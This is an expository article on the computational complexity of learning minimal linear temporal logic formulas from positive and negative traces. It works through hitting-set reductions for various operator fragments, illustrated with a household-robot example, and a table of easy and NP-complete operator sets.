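# The computational hardness of learning minimal linear temporal logic formulas from traces

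## What it means to learn a temporal formula from traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time, such as "the door stays locked until someone enters the code". Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in 1977, and engineers now use it widely to tell verification tools what a program, circuit or robot should do. Writing these specifications by hand is slow and error-prone. In their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) describe the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck for formal verification.

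A program that learns from traces takes recorded runs of a system, each marked good or bad, and looks for a formula that is true of every good run and false of every bad one. The runs might come from a distributed database that sometimes fails, from undocumented malware, or from a person showing a robot how to do a chore. Usually many formulas fit, and the hard part is finding the shortest, which is the one people want.

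### Traces and formulas

A trace is a sequence that records which basic facts, called atomic propositions, hold at each time step. For example, if a household robot has to carry a cup to the sink, three propositions can describe the cup: c means the robot is carrying it, s means it is in the sink, and t means it is on the table. In the trace ccs, the robot carries the cup for the first two steps, and the cup is in the sink at the third.

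Exactly one of the three facts holds at each step, so this trace is also a word, with c, s and t as its letters. In general, a step can record several facts or none. A robot that also logged whether the tap was running could record "cup in the sink" and "tap on" at the same step. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) works with words, while *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) allows any set of propositions at each step.

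A formula is true or false at a given step of a trace, depending only on that step and the ones after it. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. Over a finite trace with steps 1 to ℓ (the version of the logic that goes by LTLf), the rules are these:

- A proposition such as c is true at step i if the trace records c there.
- ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and) and φ ∨ ψ (or) have their ordinary meanings at step i.
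- X φ (next) is true at step i if a step i + 1 exists and φ is true there.
- F φ (eventually) is true at step i if φ is true at some step from i to ℓ.
- G φ (always) is true at step i if φ is true at every step from i to ℓ.
- φ U ψ (until) is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, with j no earlier than i, and φ is true at every step from i up to j − 1.

"Eventually" and "always" include the present step. "Until" is a little stronger than in everyday English, because ψ must come true before the trace ends. If ψ is already true, φ need not hold at all. Bathie and colleagues take U as basic and derive the other two from it, defining F φ as ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is the formula that is always true, and G φ as ¬F¬φ.

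Suppose the household wants the robot to take the cup to the sink in one go. The runs ccs and css are good. Both ctcs and ccc are bad, because in ctcs the robot sets the cup down on the table on the way, and in ccc it keeps carrying the cup and never delivers it.

| Formula | Meaning | ccs (good) | css (good) | ctcs (bad) | ccc (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X c | the robot is carrying the cup at step 2 | true | false | false | true |
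| F s | the cup is in the sink at some step | true | true | true | false |
| G c | the robot carries the cup throughout | false | false | false | true |
| X X s | the cup is in the sink at step 3 | true | true | false | false |
| c U s | the robot carries the cup until it is in the sink | true | true | false | false |

The formula c U s fails on ctcs because the cup first reaches the sink at step 4, so c would have to hold at steps 1, 2 and 3, but the cup is on the table at step 2. The formula fails on ccc because the cup never reaches the sink.

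At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next step. So ¬X c and X ¬c are different formulas. On the one-step trace c, for example, ¬X c is true and X ¬c is false. Some papers therefore add a "weak next" operator, which is true at the last step. Bathie and colleagues write X for the weak operator and X! for the strong one, which is false at the last step; here X always means the strong one. Mascle and colleagues leave negation out of most of their study, partly because moving a negation inward to the letters requires the weak operator and can lengthen the formula.

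Pnueli's original logic is about infinite traces, which suit systems that are meant to run forever. A computer can store an infinite trace only if it has a finite description, so Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, use traces made of a finite prefix and a loop that repeats forever, stored as a pair. A robot that clears tables all day might produce the prefix cs and then repeat the loop ctcs. Every step of such a trace has a successor, so ¬X c and X ¬c agree. Other formulas mean different things on infinite and finite traces. For example, GF s means "at every step, the cup is in the sink then or later". It holds on the robot's infinite trace because the cup keeps returning to the sink, but on a finite trace it means only that the cup is in the sink at the last step.

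### Samples, size and the shortest formula

A sample consists of a finite set P of positive traces and a finite set N of negative traces. A separating formula is true of every trace in P and false of every trace in N. In the robot example, P is {ccs, css} and N is {ctcs, ccc}, and the table shows that c U s separates them.

The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, so every occurrence of a proposition or operator counts once. For example, c U s has size 3, and F(t ∧ F s), "the cup is at some point on the table and after that in the sink", has size 5. Neider and Gavran instead count distinct subformulas, so a repeated part counts only once. Neider and Roy give the example (p U G q) ∨ X(G q), whose tree has eight nodes but which has only six distinct subformulas, because G q and q each appear twice. The choice of measure can change which of two formulas is smaller. A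 proposition with six X's in front of it has size 7 by either measure, so it is smaller than Neider and Roy's example by tree size but larger by distinct subformulas. For highly repetitive formulas, the number of tree nodes can be exponentially larger than the number of distinct subformulas.

A minimal formula is a separating formula of the smallest possible size. In the robot sample that size is 3, which is easy to check by hand. Of the three formulas of size 1, c is true of all four runs and the other two are true of none. A formula of size 2 puts one of ¬, X, F and G in front of a letter. This gives twelve candidates, and each misclassifies at least one run. For instance, F s wrongly accepts ctcs, and X c wrongly rejects css.

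X X s also has size 3 and separates the sample just as well as c U s, but only because both good runs happen to have the cup in the sink at step 3. Adding a good run in which the robot had further to walk, cccs, would rule out X X s but not c U s. Neider and Gavran point out that a sample can have several minimal formulas with different meanings, and their definition of the task doesn't rank them. A learner can therefore find a minimal formula that isn't what the person had in mind, and whether it does depends partly on the sample.

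The learning problem comes in two versions. The search problem is to find a separating formula of minimal size, given P and N. The yes/no problem is to decide whether there is a separating formula of size at most k, given P, N and a number k. For the robot, the answer is no when k is 2 and yes when k is 3. Complexity theory deals mostly with yes/no problems. The search problem is at least as hard as the yes/no problem here, because a fast program for finding a minimal formula would also answer the yes/no problem quickly by comparing that formula's size with k. Both versions belong to passive learning, in which the learner gets a fixed sample and cannot ask for more labels.

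Why insist on the smallest formula? If any separating formula will do, there is hardly a problem left. One can simply spell out the positive traces:

(c ∧ X(c ∧ X s)) ∨ (c ∧ X(s ∧ X s))

This formula lists the contents of ccs and css step by step and joins the two lists with "or". It has size 15, compared with 3 for c U s. It separates the sample, but it only restates the data. On the new run cccs, in which the robot does what the household wants, the long formula is false and c U s is true.

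Neider and Gavran describe a recipe that gives a slightly smaller formula. For each pair of a positive and a negative trace, it uses a formula that points to the first step at which they differ. It joins the formulas for each positive trace with ∧, then joins the results with ∨. For the robot this gives (X c ∧ X X s) ∨ (X s ∧ X s), which has size 12 and rejects cccs as well. (Neider and Roy print the recipe with ∧ and ∨ swapped, which does not separate this sample because it would require X s of the run ccs.) The recipe is still useful because it shows that a separating formula exists whenever no trace is in both P and N, so a program that tries size 1, then size 2, and so on must eventually stop.

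A formula that describes every step of a finite trace can also be true of a longer trace. If the robot put the cup back on the table after delivering it, the bad run ccst would begin with the good run ccs, so the description of ccs would have to specify that the trace ends there, for example with ¬X⊤. This can be impossible without negation. Any negation-free formula that is true of the one-step trace s is also true of ss, so no such formula accepts s and rejects ss.

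Neider and Gavran justify minimizing size mainly by arguing that people have to read the result, and larger formulas are generally harder to understand. They also regard a formula that lists all the differences as overfitted to the sample. The robot example supports this second point, though X X s shows that a short formula can overfit too.

### What NP-hard means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with input size. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time for inputs of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The class NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears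 the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). A proposed group can be checked by looking up each pair, but nobody knows a method for finding one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

A program can check a candidate formula by evaluating its smallest parts at every step of every trace, then the parts built from those, and so on up to the whole formula. This is quick unless the formula is very large compared with the sample. Finding a good candidate is harder because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their size.

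A reduction is the tool for comparing two problems. It is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same yes/no answer. If A reduces to B, a fast algorithm for B also solves A fast, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Nobody has to construct all those reductions each time. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to take one problem already known to be NP-hard and reduce it *to* the new one. (The direction matters: a reduction from the new problem to an old hard one proves nothing about hardness.)

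For temporal formulas, a convenient starting point is a problem called hitting set, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. The input is a list of sets and a number k, and the question is whether some choice of at most k elements touches every set in the list. Suppose the household robot can carry only a few tools, and four messes are waiting:

| Mess | Cloth | Brush | Vacuum | Mop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
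| Spilled tea | yes | | | yes |
| Dust | yes | | yes | |
| Crumbs | | yes | yes | |
| Mud | | yes | | yes |

Each row of the table is the set of tools that would deal with one mess, and the robot has to choose tools so that every row contains at least one of them, which is the hitting set problem. It is also the set cover problem, because each column is the set of messes that one tool would deal with, and the robot needs a few columns that together cover all the messes. Either way, no single tool is enough, but the cloth and the brush together are. This is easy to see with four tools. With 100 tools there are about 10^30 possible selections, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the smallest adequate one in polynomial time.

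NP-hardness rules out a fast exact algorithm only if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every problem in NP, including hitting set, would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Konstantin Kakaes wrote about it in *Transformation*, a weekly Quanta Magazine column. He was reporting on two proofs, by Anthropic and OpenAI, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that many experts saw as a prerequisite for it. It is unclear whether those proofs bring the original question any closer to an answer. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

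Saying that a problem needs exponential time is a stronger claim than saying it is NP-hard. The best-known claim of this stronger kind was the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether a certain kind of Boolean formula has an assignment of true and false that makes it true. The hypothesis was that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with n variables. It was refuted in October 2026. Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) how OpenAI published a proof, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) came out almost at the same time. The new algorithms take time with an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Their running time still outgrows every polynomial, so the result doesn't settle P versus NP, and NP-hardness proofs remain valid. It doesn't make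 anyone's software faster either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could hold.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is both exact and fast on *all* inputs, but few or many of the inputs people have in practice may be difficult. Fortnow notes more generally that P ≠ NP could be true even if existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

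### Where the problem came from

Practical work on this problem grew out of specification mining, which tries to recover a program's rules from its code or behaviour. Bathie and colleagues trace specification mining back to work by Wegbreit and Caplain in the 1970s; Ammons, Bodík and Larus later gave it its name. Early tools looked for fixed patterns, such as two events that strictly alternate. Texada, from 2015, was the first tool to support all LTLf formulas, but users had to supply a template for it to fill in. In 2018 Neider and Gavran removed the need for templates with a learner that uses a SAT solver, a program that finds satisfying assignments of Boolean formulas, to search for formulas. Camacho and McIlraith published a closely related method in 2019. Early theoretical work concerned finite automata, machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. Gold proved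 in 1978 that finding the smallest deterministic automaton consistent with a set of labelled words is NP-hard. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent automaton whose size is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the smallest. Mascle and colleagues present logical formulas as one way to avoid these difficulties, since a formula's syntax gives a search more structure to work with than an automaton does. Formulas are also easier to read, but finding the smallest one is still NP-hard.

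## Proofs that finding the smallest formula is NP-hard

Most of the proofs reduce from a hitting set problem. They build a sample in which short separating formulas correspond to small hitting sets, then prove the correspondence in both directions. Proving that a small hitting set gives a short formula is usually easy, because it is enough to write the formula down. The converse is harder, because a short formula could have any shape and might separate the sample for a reason unrelated to hitting sets.

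Suppose the household robot faces three messes and has four tools, numbered 1 to 4. Tools 1 and 2 can each deal with the first mess, 2 and 3 with the second, and 3 and 4 with the third. In the notation of the hitting set problem, the sets are T₁ = {1, 2}, T₂ = {2, 3} and T₃ = {3, 4}. No single tool can deal with all three messes, but tools 2 and 3 together can, as can 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. There are several ways to turn this problem into a sample, depending on which operators the formulas may use.

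### "Eventually" with "or"

The simplest proof, by Mascle and colleagues, concerns formulas built with F and ∨. Each tool has its own letter, a₁ to a₄, and b is a spare letter. Each mess becomes a positive word with one position per tool. Position i holds aᵢ if tool i deals with the mess, and b otherwise. The only negative word consists entirely of b's.

| Word | Label | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| First mess | positive | a₁ a₂ b b |
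| Second mess | positive | b a₂ a₃ b |
| Third mess | positive | b b a₃ a₄ |
| Spare word | negative | b b b b |

Tools 2 and 3 give the formula F(a₂ ∨ a₃), which means "a₂ or a₃ occurs somewhere". It is true of the three positive words and false of bbbb, and it has size 4. In general, k tools that together deal with every mess give a formula with k letters, k − 1 ∨ symbols and one F, so its size is 2k.

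For the other direction, take any separating formula of size at most 2k. Each operator joins at most two parts, so a formula with L letters has at least 2L − 1 nodes. This formula therefore contains at most k letters, so at most k tools have letters in it. It remains to show that these tools deal with every mess.

Suppose the formula contains neither a₁ nor a₂. The positive word a₁a₂bb and the negative word bbbb differ only in their first two positions, so any letter of the formula that is true at a position of a₁a₂bb must be b, which is also true at that position of bbbb. The operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨ preserve this relation because the two words have the same length and making part of a formula true at more positions never makes the whole false. The relation therefore extends from the letters to the whole formula. If the formula is true of a₁a₂bb, it is also true of bbbb, so it doesn't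 separate the sample.

The argument applies to separating formulas of any form, not only those like F(a₂ ∨ a₃). For example, X(a₂ ∨ X a₃), which has size 5, also separates the sample and also names tools 2 and 3. The proof therefore covers every fragment (the set of formulas that use only certain operators) that allows F and ∨, including those that also allow G, X or ∧.

Adding negation would break the proof, because the formula ¬G b ("not every letter is b") has size 3 and separates the sample without mentioning any tool. The proof also needs an alphabet (the set of available letters) that grows with the number of tools. If the alphabet is fixed, formulas with only F and ∨ are easy to learn.

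### "Eventually" with "and"

The reduction for F and ∧ is older and comes from the first study of the problem's complexity, *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2021). Mascle and colleagues present it with a more detailed proof. The reduction uses a single positive word, which lists all the tools in order after a starting letter a₀. For each mess, it adds a negative word, which is the positive word without the tools that deal with that mess.

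| Word | Label | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | positive | a₀ a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄ |
| First mess | negative | a₀ a₃ a₄ |
| Second mess | negative | a₀ a₁ a₄ |
| Third mess | negative | a₀ a₁ a₂ |

Here tools 2 and 3 give the formula F(a₂ ∧ F a₃), which means "a₂ occurs, and a₃ occurs then or later". The words for the first two messes contain no a₂, and the word for the third contains no a₃, so none of them satisfies the formula. Its size is 5. With k tools, the formula has size 3k − 1.

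The other direction depends on a lemma about the shape of formulas. When there is only one positive word, any separating formula built from F and ∧ can give way to a single nested chain

F(x₁ ∧ F(x₂ ∧ … ∧ F x_r))

that also separates the sample and is no larger. The outermost F may be missing, in which case x₁ has to be the first letter of the word. A chain with r letters has size 3r − 1, or 3r − 2 without the outermost F. It is true of the words in which x₁ to x_r occur in that order, except that equal neighbours in the chain can share a position, because "eventually" includes the present step.

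To find the chain, one works outwards from the letters, always with the positive word in view:

- A single letter is already a chain, without the outermost F.
- For F ψ, find a position of the positive word where ψ is true, build the chain for ψ from there, and put an F in front if it has none.
- For φ ∧ ψ, build a chain for each part. Mark the positions in the positive word where the letters of both chains occur, then read off all the marked letters from left to right. The new chain contains both old ones.

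For example, F(a₁ ∧ F a₃) ∧ F(a₂ ∧ F a₃) has size 11. Its marked letters are a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the chain F(a₁ ∧ F(a₂ ∧ F a₃)) has size 8. Merging never increases the size. Two chains with r and s letters, joined by ∧, have (3r − 1) + (3s − 1) + 1 nodes, the same as one chain with r + s letters, and any shared position makes the merged chain smaller. At every stage, the positive word satisfies the chain and the chain implies the formula it replaces, so the chain also rejects every negative word that the original formula rejected.

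The lemma can fail when there is more than one positive word. For example, F a ∧ F b is true of both ab and ba and false of aa and bb. But a chain fixes the order in which a and b appear, so F(a ∧ F b) is false of ba, and F(b ∧ F a) is false of ab.

By the lemma, a separating formula of size at most 3k − 1 gives a chain with at most k letters. We can drop the letter a₀ because every word starts with it, and the remaining letters correspond to at most k tools. Tools appear in increasing order in every word, so a negative word fails the chain only if one of those letters is missing from it. A tool is missing from a mess's word only if it deals with that mess, so the chain's tools together deal with all the messes.

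### "Next" with "and", over two letters

Both of those reductions need a new letter for every tool. With the operator X, two letters are enough, because a formula can pick out an exact position, and position i can stand for tool i. This reduction also comes from Fijalkow and Lagarde, who state it in terms of set cover, where each tool is the set of messes it handles.

The positive word is aaaaa, one letter longer than the number of tools. Each mess gives a negative word with b at the positions of the tools that deal with it, and aaaab is an extra negative word.

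| Word | Label | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| All a's | positive | aaaaa |
| First mess | negative | bbaaa |
| Second mess | negative | abbaa |
| Third mess | negative | aabba |
| Extra word | negative | aaaab |

Tools 2 and 3 now give the formula X(a ∧ X(a ∧ XX a)), which has size 9 and requires an a at positions 2, 3 and 5. It rejects the first two messes at position 2, the third at position 3 and the extra word at position 5.

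Any formula built from X and ∧ is a list of requirements of the form "letter x at position p". The smallest way to write such a list is to nest the requirements from left to right, so that later ones reuse the X's of earlier ones. For example, X a ∧ XX a ∧ XXXX a has size 12, while the nested version, X(a ∧ X(a ∧ XX a)), has size 9. If there are w requirements and the last concerns position p, the nested formula has p − 1 X's, w letters and w − 1 ∧'s, for a total of p + 2(w − 1) nodes.

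This size depends on the last position as well as the number of requirements, and the extra word aaaab removes the dependence on position. Without it, tools 2 and 3 would give X(a ∧ X a), of size 5, while tools 2 and 4 would give X(a ∧ XX a), of size 6. With many tools, three near the start of the word could give a shorter formula than two near the end. Because of aaaab, every separating formula has to check position 5, so the X's always contribute four nodes and the size varies only with the number of tools.

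To get from a separating formula to a selection of tools, we first rewrite it in nested form. The formula is true of aaaaa, so it requires only a's, and it is false of aaaab, so one of its requirements concerns position 5. Each mess's word must fail a requirement at one of the other positions, where it has a b, and that position is the number of a tool that deals with the mess. With ℓ tools in total, some k of them are enough exactly when there is a separating formula of size at most ℓ + 1 + 2k. The 2021 paper gives this threshold as ℓ + 2k − 1, which is two too small. For the robot it would be 7, but the minimal formula has size 9. Mascle and colleagues give the correct threshold and also withdraw the earlier paper's claim about how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the minimal size for X and ∧. Neither correction affects the NP-hardness.

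Fijalkow and Lagarde showed that the same words still work when formulas may also use F and ∨. F does not help, because any such formula that is true at a later position of aaaaa is also true one position earlier in aaaab. The words no longer work if G is allowed, because G a, which has size 2, is true of aaaaa and false of all four negative words.

Mascle and colleagues therefore build much longer words. In the robot's case, they add 13 a's to the end of each of the five words and join the results into a block z of 90 letters. The new positive word is 14 copies of z, or 1,260 letters. Each new negative word is the part of the positive word that starts where the corresponding old negative word appears in the first copy of z. Each word therefore keeps its original first five letters, and the old formula of size 9 still separates the sample.

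G is now useless, because anything that is always true in the positive word is also always true in a final part of it. F is useless too, because a formula of size at most 13 cannot distinguish 13 copies of z from 14, so if it holds somewhere in the positive word, it also holds somewhere in the negative ones. (Larger formulas don't matter, since 13 nodes are enough to spell out aaaaa.) This leaves X, ∧ and ∨. Since there is only one positive word, ∨ doesn't help either, because a disjunction can be replaced by whichever side is true of that word. So allowing all five operators gives no smaller formula than using only X and ∧. Swapping the positive and negative words gives the same result for X and ∨.

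### Three letters and no "next"

A formula needs X to specify a position and a large alphabet to have a separate letter for each tool. Two letters are too few when the formula uses only F and ∧. Fijalkow and Lagarde observed that such a formula over a and b can only specify the first letter and a minimum number of switches between a and b.

Mascle and colleagues add a third letter, c, as a separator, and let each tool correspond to a block between two c's. In the positive word, every block consists of ab repeated M + 1 times, where M is a number that depends on how many tools there are. In the negative word for a mess, the blocks of the tools that deal with it are shorter by one ab. For four tools M is 14:

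| Word | Label | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| All blocks long | positive | c(ab)¹⁵c(ab)¹⁵c(ab)¹⁵c(ab)¹⁵c |
| First mess | negative | c(ab)¹⁴c(ab)¹⁴c(ab)¹⁵c(ab)¹⁵c |
| Second mess | negative | c(ab)¹⁵c(ab)¹⁴c(ab)¹⁴c(ab)¹⁵c |
| Third mess | negative | c(ab)¹⁵c(ab)¹⁵c(ab)¹⁴c(ab)¹⁴c |

A separating formula has to detect that some block is too short. The blocks alternate between a and b because a chain cannot count repetitions of one letter: F(a ∧ F a) is true of a single a. To detect a short block with a chain, one spells out all 30 letters of the long version. The other blocks need only a single ab, which keeps the neighbouring c's apart. For tools 2 and 3, this gives the chain for

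c ab c (ab)¹⁵ c (ab)¹⁵ c ab c,

which has 69 letters and size 206. If one tool were enough for all the messes, a chain of size 122 would do.

The question in the reduction is therefore whether there is a separating formula of size at most 122. The answer should be no, since the robot needs two tools, but this is difficult to prove. In the reduction for F and ∨, counting letters was enough, because a formula that doesn't contain a tool's letter cannot depend on that tool. Here any formula can include a, b and c with very little increase in size, and its letters don't indicate which tools it corresponds to. The proof has to show that distinguishing 14 repetitions from 15 requires a large formula, whatever its shape, and that no formula can handle several blocks at the size needed for one.

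If formulas cannot use G, the chain lemma handles this. As before, ∨ does not help when there is only one positive word, so we can assume that the formula is a chain. We match its letters to the positive word and count how many fall in each block. If fewer than 28 fell in block 1 and fewer than 28 in block 2, the chain would also fit into the word for the first mess, where these two blocks have 28 letters each. The same holds for the other messes, so every mess has a tool whose block receives at least 28 letters of the chain. These tools together deal with all the messes, so there are at least two of them, and the chain has at least 56 letters and size at least 166.

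This argument doesn't work with G, because formulas with G don't reduce to chains. Mascle and colleagues instead follow the evaluation of an arbitrary formula and track what is left of the positive word and of each negative word. The remainder of a negative word either lines up with that of the positive word or is one ab behind. For every such situation, they estimate how many nodes a formula still needs. A formula can eliminate a negative word that is one ab behind by reading to the end of the current block, which takes about three nodes per letter. Otherwise it has to deal with a later block, which takes 6(M − 1) nodes per tool. They then go through the operators one at a time and show that a formula is never smaller than the estimate for the situation it has to resolve.

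The resulting lower bound is 6(M − 1) nodes for each tool that the robot needs, so 156 in this case, well above 122. Setting M = 3m + 2, where m is the total number of tools, guarantees such a gap in general, because needing one more tool always adds more nodes than the 9m + 2 used to locate the blocks.

The lower bound also holds for formulas with negated letters. Negating a formula turns F into G, ∧ into ∨ and letters into negated letters without changing its size, so the same bound applies to formulas built from G and ∨ if the words for the messes become the positive ones. The matching short formula is harder to find. Without negation, it has to express "not a" as b ∨ c, and each of its parts has to locate its block separately. The blocks must therefore be longer, with M = 2m², to outweigh the added size.

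### "Until", and traces that never change

The 2021 paper covered three fragments: X with ∧, F with ∧, and F, X, ∧ and ∨ together. In December 2023, two groups independently went further. Mascle and colleagues' paper, revised in 2026, leaves out "until" (U). Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023) proved hardness for full LTL, including U and negation, over infinite traces in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*.

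The proof starts from 3-SAT. Each variable x gets two propositions, x and x̄, for "true" and "false". Each clause becomes a positive trace in which its literals hold at every step, and each variable adds a positive trace in which x and x̄ both hold at every step. In the only negative trace, no proposition ever holds. With m variables, the size limit is 2m − 1, just enough to join m propositions with ∨. An assignment that satisfies all the clauses gives a separating formula, the disjunction containing x for each true variable and x̄ for each false one.

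Going back from a formula to an assignment is much harder. In an example with three variables, x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ separates the sample and clearly corresponds to setting all three variables to true. But (x₁ ⇔ x₂) ⇒ x₃ also has size 5 and separates the sample, and it is unclear which assignment it represents. Bordais and colleagues needed a long argument to show that a suitable assignment always exists.

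Bordais, Neider and Roy dropped this approach in a longer study, *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024), a version of which appeared at the theory conference STACS in 2025. Following Mascle and colleagues, they start almost all their proofs from hitting set, because a hitting set is easier to extract from a formula than an assignment is. Their main reduction takes the words from the proof for F and ∨ and compresses each into a single step that repeats forever. This is possible because several propositions may hold at once.

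| Trace | Label | What holds at every step |
|---|---|---|
| First mess | positive | a₁, a₂, b₃, b₄ |
| Second mess | positive | b₁, a₂, a₃, b₄ |
| Third mess | positive | b₁, b₂, a₃, a₄ |
| Spare trace | negative | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ |

Tools 2 and 3 give the formula a₂ ∨ a₃, which has size 3, and k tools give a formula of size 2k − 1. Each tool now has its own b, so the shortcut ¬G b is no longer available.

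Conversely, take a separating formula of size at most 2k − 1. Even though size counts only distinct subformulas, the formula contains at most k different propositions, since it takes k − 1 binary operators to join k of them. Suppose that none of these propositions belongs to tool 1 or tool 2. The trace for the first mess and the negative trace differ only in the propositions of those two tools, so the formula has the same truth value on both, whatever operators it contains, including U and negation. It therefore cannot separate them.

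For full LTL, the problem is already NP-hard on traces that repeat one step forever. On such a trace, X φ, F φ and G φ all mean the same as φ, and the only difficulty is choosing which propositions to mention. In the proofs for two and three letters, the choice of letters is trivial, and the hard part is choosing which positions or stretches of the trace to check. A robot's log could be hard to learn from for either reason, because it records hundreds of facts at each step or because it records three facts over a long run.

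If "until" (U) is the only binary operator, traces that never change are not enough to prove hardness. On such a trace, φ U ψ means the same as ψ, so every formula reduces to a single proposition or its negation, and the learner can try them all. Bordais and colleagues therefore use traces that change for as many steps as there are tools to show that U alone is enough for hardness.

Each of these traces has a set of tools attached to it. The negative trace has all four, and the positive trace for a mess has only the tools that do *not* deal with it. For tools 2 and 3, the separating formula is b₂₃ U b₁₂, where the two propositions behave as follows:

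- b₁₂ is false at steps 1 and 2 if the trace has tool 2, and otherwise it always holds.
- b₂₃ is false at steps 2 and 3 if the trace has tool 3, and otherwise it always holds.

In the negative trace, b₁₂ first becomes true at step 3, but b₂₃ is false at step 2, so the formula is false. The traces for the first two messes don't have tool 2, so b₁₂ holds from the start and the formula is true immediately. The trace for the third mess has tool 2 but not tool 3, so b₂₃ holds throughout, b₁₂ becomes true at step 3, and the formula is true. Larger selections of tools give longer chains of U's. The proof in the other direction again works by counting propositions, since a mess's trace differs from the negative one only in propositions that belong to the tools that deal with it.

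Bordais and colleagues treat fourteen binary operators in this way and find that any one of them is enough to make the problem NP-hard. Their proofs are, as they note, considerably easier than those for alphabets of two or three letters, because the number of propositions can grow with the input. Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of result. Mascle and colleagues list as an open problem whether learning is NP-complete when "until" is added to their other operators over a fixed alphabet.

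## Which operators and definitions make the problem easy or hard

The reductions show that learning is NP-hard. To be NP-complete, the problem must also be in NP, and it might not be if the smallest separating formula were too long to check in polynomial time. The formula's maximum length relative to the input size depends on how the size limit k is encoded.

### How long the smallest formula can be

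Complexity theorists normally write numbers in binary. The size limit k = 1,024 then takes only 11 digits but allows a formula with 1,024 nodes, and each further digit doubles the allowed size. With a small sample and a 100-digit limit, the smallest separating formula might conceivably be too long to write down. Writing k in unary, as a row of k marks, removes this difficulty. The input is then at least as long as the formula, so checking the formula takes polynomial time.

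Mascle and colleagues write the size limit k in binary, so they had to show that no sample requires an exponentially long formula. They do this with the short formula property, which says that if some formula in a fragment separates a sample, then so does a formula in the same fragment whose size is polynomial in the total length of the traces and the number of letters. If k is larger than this polynomial bound, an algorithm can use the bound instead. They prove the property for all 32 subsets of the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨.

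When ∨ is not available, the proof starts from any separating formula φ, which may be very large. For each negative word, it finds a short formula that follows from φ and is false on that word. These short formulas are true on every positive word because φ is, so joining them with ∧ gives a new separating formula.

For example, suppose φ is F(c ∧ X s), "at some step the robot is carrying the cup, and at the next step the cup is in the sink". Take the negative word cts, in which the robot puts the cup on the table and a person moves it to the sink. At every step of this word, part of c ∧ X s is false:

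- At step 1, X s is false, because the cup is on the table at step 2.
- At step 2, c is false.
- At step 3, c is false again.

Joining these parts in order gives the reason F(X s ∧ F(c ∧ F c)). It follows from φ because any step where c and X s both hold satisfies all three parts. It is false of cts because X s holds only at step 2, and the robot doesn't carry the cup at that step or later.

Here the reason is longer than φ, but however large φ is, the reason for cts has at most three parts, one for each letter of the word. Each part is a letter, with or without G, after a row of X's. If there are n negative words and no word in the sample has more than ℓ letters, all the reasons together have size less than nℓ(ℓ + 3). For 100 negative words and a maximum length of 50, that is fewer than 265,000 nodes. The bound is polynomial, which is all that membership in NP requires.

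When ∨ is available and ∧ is not, Mascle and colleagues find, for each positive word, a short formula that is true of the word and implies φ, then join these formulas with ∨. This is harder than the reverse case, with ∧ but not ∨, because G does not distribute over ∨ ("always (c or s)" is weaker than "(always c) or (always s)"), and the bound rises to n(7ℓ³ + 2).

With both ∧ and ∨, one can usually build a separating formula directly from the words instead of starting from φ. If X and G are also available, the positive word ccs gives c ∧ X c ∧ XXG s, which is true of ccs, ccss, ccsss and so on. Joining one such formula per positive word with ∨ separates the sample, unless some negative word is a positive word with extra copies of its last letter. In that case no formula built from these operators separates the sample, because without negation any formula true of ccs is also true of ccss.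 The proofs for the other operator sets likewise show that either an explicit short formula works or no formula in the fragment does.

### Thirteen easy sets of operators

Over a fixed alphabet, the problem is in P if the available operators include none of the pairs {X, ∧}, {X, ∨}, {F, ∧} and {G, ∨}. Otherwise it is NP-complete. This makes 13 of the 32 sets easy and 19 hard.

| Available operators | Fixed alphabet | Alphabet part of the input |
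|---|---|---|
| Any of F, G and X, without ∧ or ∨ | in P | in P |
| ∧, ∨ or both, without F, G or X | in P | in P |
| G and ∧ | in P | in P |
| F and ∨ | in P | NP-complete |
| X with ∧ or ∨, and possibly others | NP-complete, already with two letters | NP-complete |
| F with ∧, or G with ∨, and possibly others except X | NP-complete, already with three letters | NP-complete |

For each easy set, Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a minimal formula or reports that no separating formula exists.

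If only F, G and X are available, a formula is a single letter with a row of operators in front of it. Most rows are redundant on finite words:

- FF means the same as F, and GG the same as G.
- FX means the same as XF, so the X's can move to the front.
- GX is never true, because the last step has no next step.
- FG and GF both mean that what follows is true at the last step.

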